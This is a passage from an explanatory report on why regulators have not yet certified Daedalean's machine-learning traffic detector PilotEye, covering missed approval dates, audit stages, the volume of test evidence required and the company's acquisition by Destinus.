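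EASA's stated reason for the condition was that the rules for small aeroplanes did not adequately cover explainability or the ethics-based assessment that its concept paper requires. This reason is narrower than the list of problems with DO-178C might suggest, and both ARP4754A and DO-178C remained listed as advisory material. An applicant therefore had to work with the conventional standards and a concept paper that was four months old. EASA saw no need for a separate public consultation because it had already consulted on the paper for ten weeks.

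### Moving dates

In its roadmap, Daedalean expected level C certification of its traffic detection in 2023. It planned to certify its landing guidance the same year and raise that to level B for emergency automatic landing in 2024. Warwick later reported in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* that the traffic detector would probably be approved by early 2025. AIN's *Situational intelligence certifiable AI empowering pilots* (June 2025) gave the end of 2025 as the expected approval date for both PilotEye and a helicopter version called Ailumina Vista. Daedalean's chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, gave the same date in Scerri's *Inside Daedalean's push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era* (2025).

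By then the project had passed two of its four audits. The FAA's audits usually cover planning, development, verification and the final product, in that order. The first two had taken three and a half years, and the new date left about six months for the other two. AOPA reported in October 2025 that the third had been due to start that summer and that PilotEye was still uncertified.

Neither the companies nor the regulators appear to have announced an approval by early December 2026. There is no public sign that an authority has approved any other learned vision function for civil aircraft since then.

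### Why PilotEye is late

Part of the technical explanation is the amount of evidence involved. Gouverneur told Scerri that Daedalean had divided the world into regions and was flying an aircraft and a helicopter across Europe and the United States, over terrain ranging from deserts to mountains. In mid-2025, only months before it hoped to finish, the company was using these flights to collect training data and to test.

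By the 3 / r rule, testers need about 300 independent encounters without a miss to show that a detector misses no more than one aircraft in 100, which is a modest target. Showing this separately for gliders, helicopters and light aircraft, each against sky, forest, desert and snow, would take 3,600 encounters, or 600 hours of flying at ten minutes per encounter. These numbers are illustrative, but a detector could perform well while its developers are still years from having the evidence to prove it. Nobody has published a failed test of PilotEye, so the delay is not evidence that the system works badly.

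Another explanation is that the procedure was new to everyone. In an earlier interview with Aerospace Testing International, Avidyne's founder, Dan Schwinn, said the certification date was at risk "due to the novelty of the system". Gouverneur told AOPA that nobody had begun testing the new concepts in practice before this project, and that the FAA and EASA were watching each other's progress to stay aligned. EASA also replaced its first concept paper during the project.

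Novelty cannot be the whole explanation. The authorities issued their first terms about four months after the application, so any delay came from applying them. Daedalean had helped EASA develop learning assurance and knew it better than most applicants would. Collins and Embraer also needed new terms and got them. Their functions may have taken a long time too. Almost ten years separate Embraer's patent application from ANAC's announcement, but that period includes development, and the companies have not published dates for the certification work alone.

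Daedalean's priorities may also have changed. Destinus, a European maker of uncrewed aircraft, announced in August 2025 that it would buy the company. Aerospace Testing International reported in January 2026 that Destinus had completed the purchase for about $225 million. Destinus said that Daedalean would continue its civil work, but it also wanted to speed up military uses such as navigation without satellites and guidance for interceptors and cruise missiles. Gouverneur moved to a post running military programmes. The market for uncertified military products may look more attractive than the market for private aircraft, where every sale depends on an approval that keeps being delayed.

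The sale came too late to explain the missed dates of 2023 and early 2025, although the company may have had undisclosed commercial problems before then. Those dates were most likely missed because the procedure was new and the technical task was hard. The authorities had to decide what evidence was enough while Daedalean was still finding out how much it could collect. A change of priorities is a more plausible reason for the lack of an approval in 2026. That explanation would be stronger if it emerged that PilotEye had passed its verification audit before the work slowed, because the auditors would already have accepted the hardest technical evidence.
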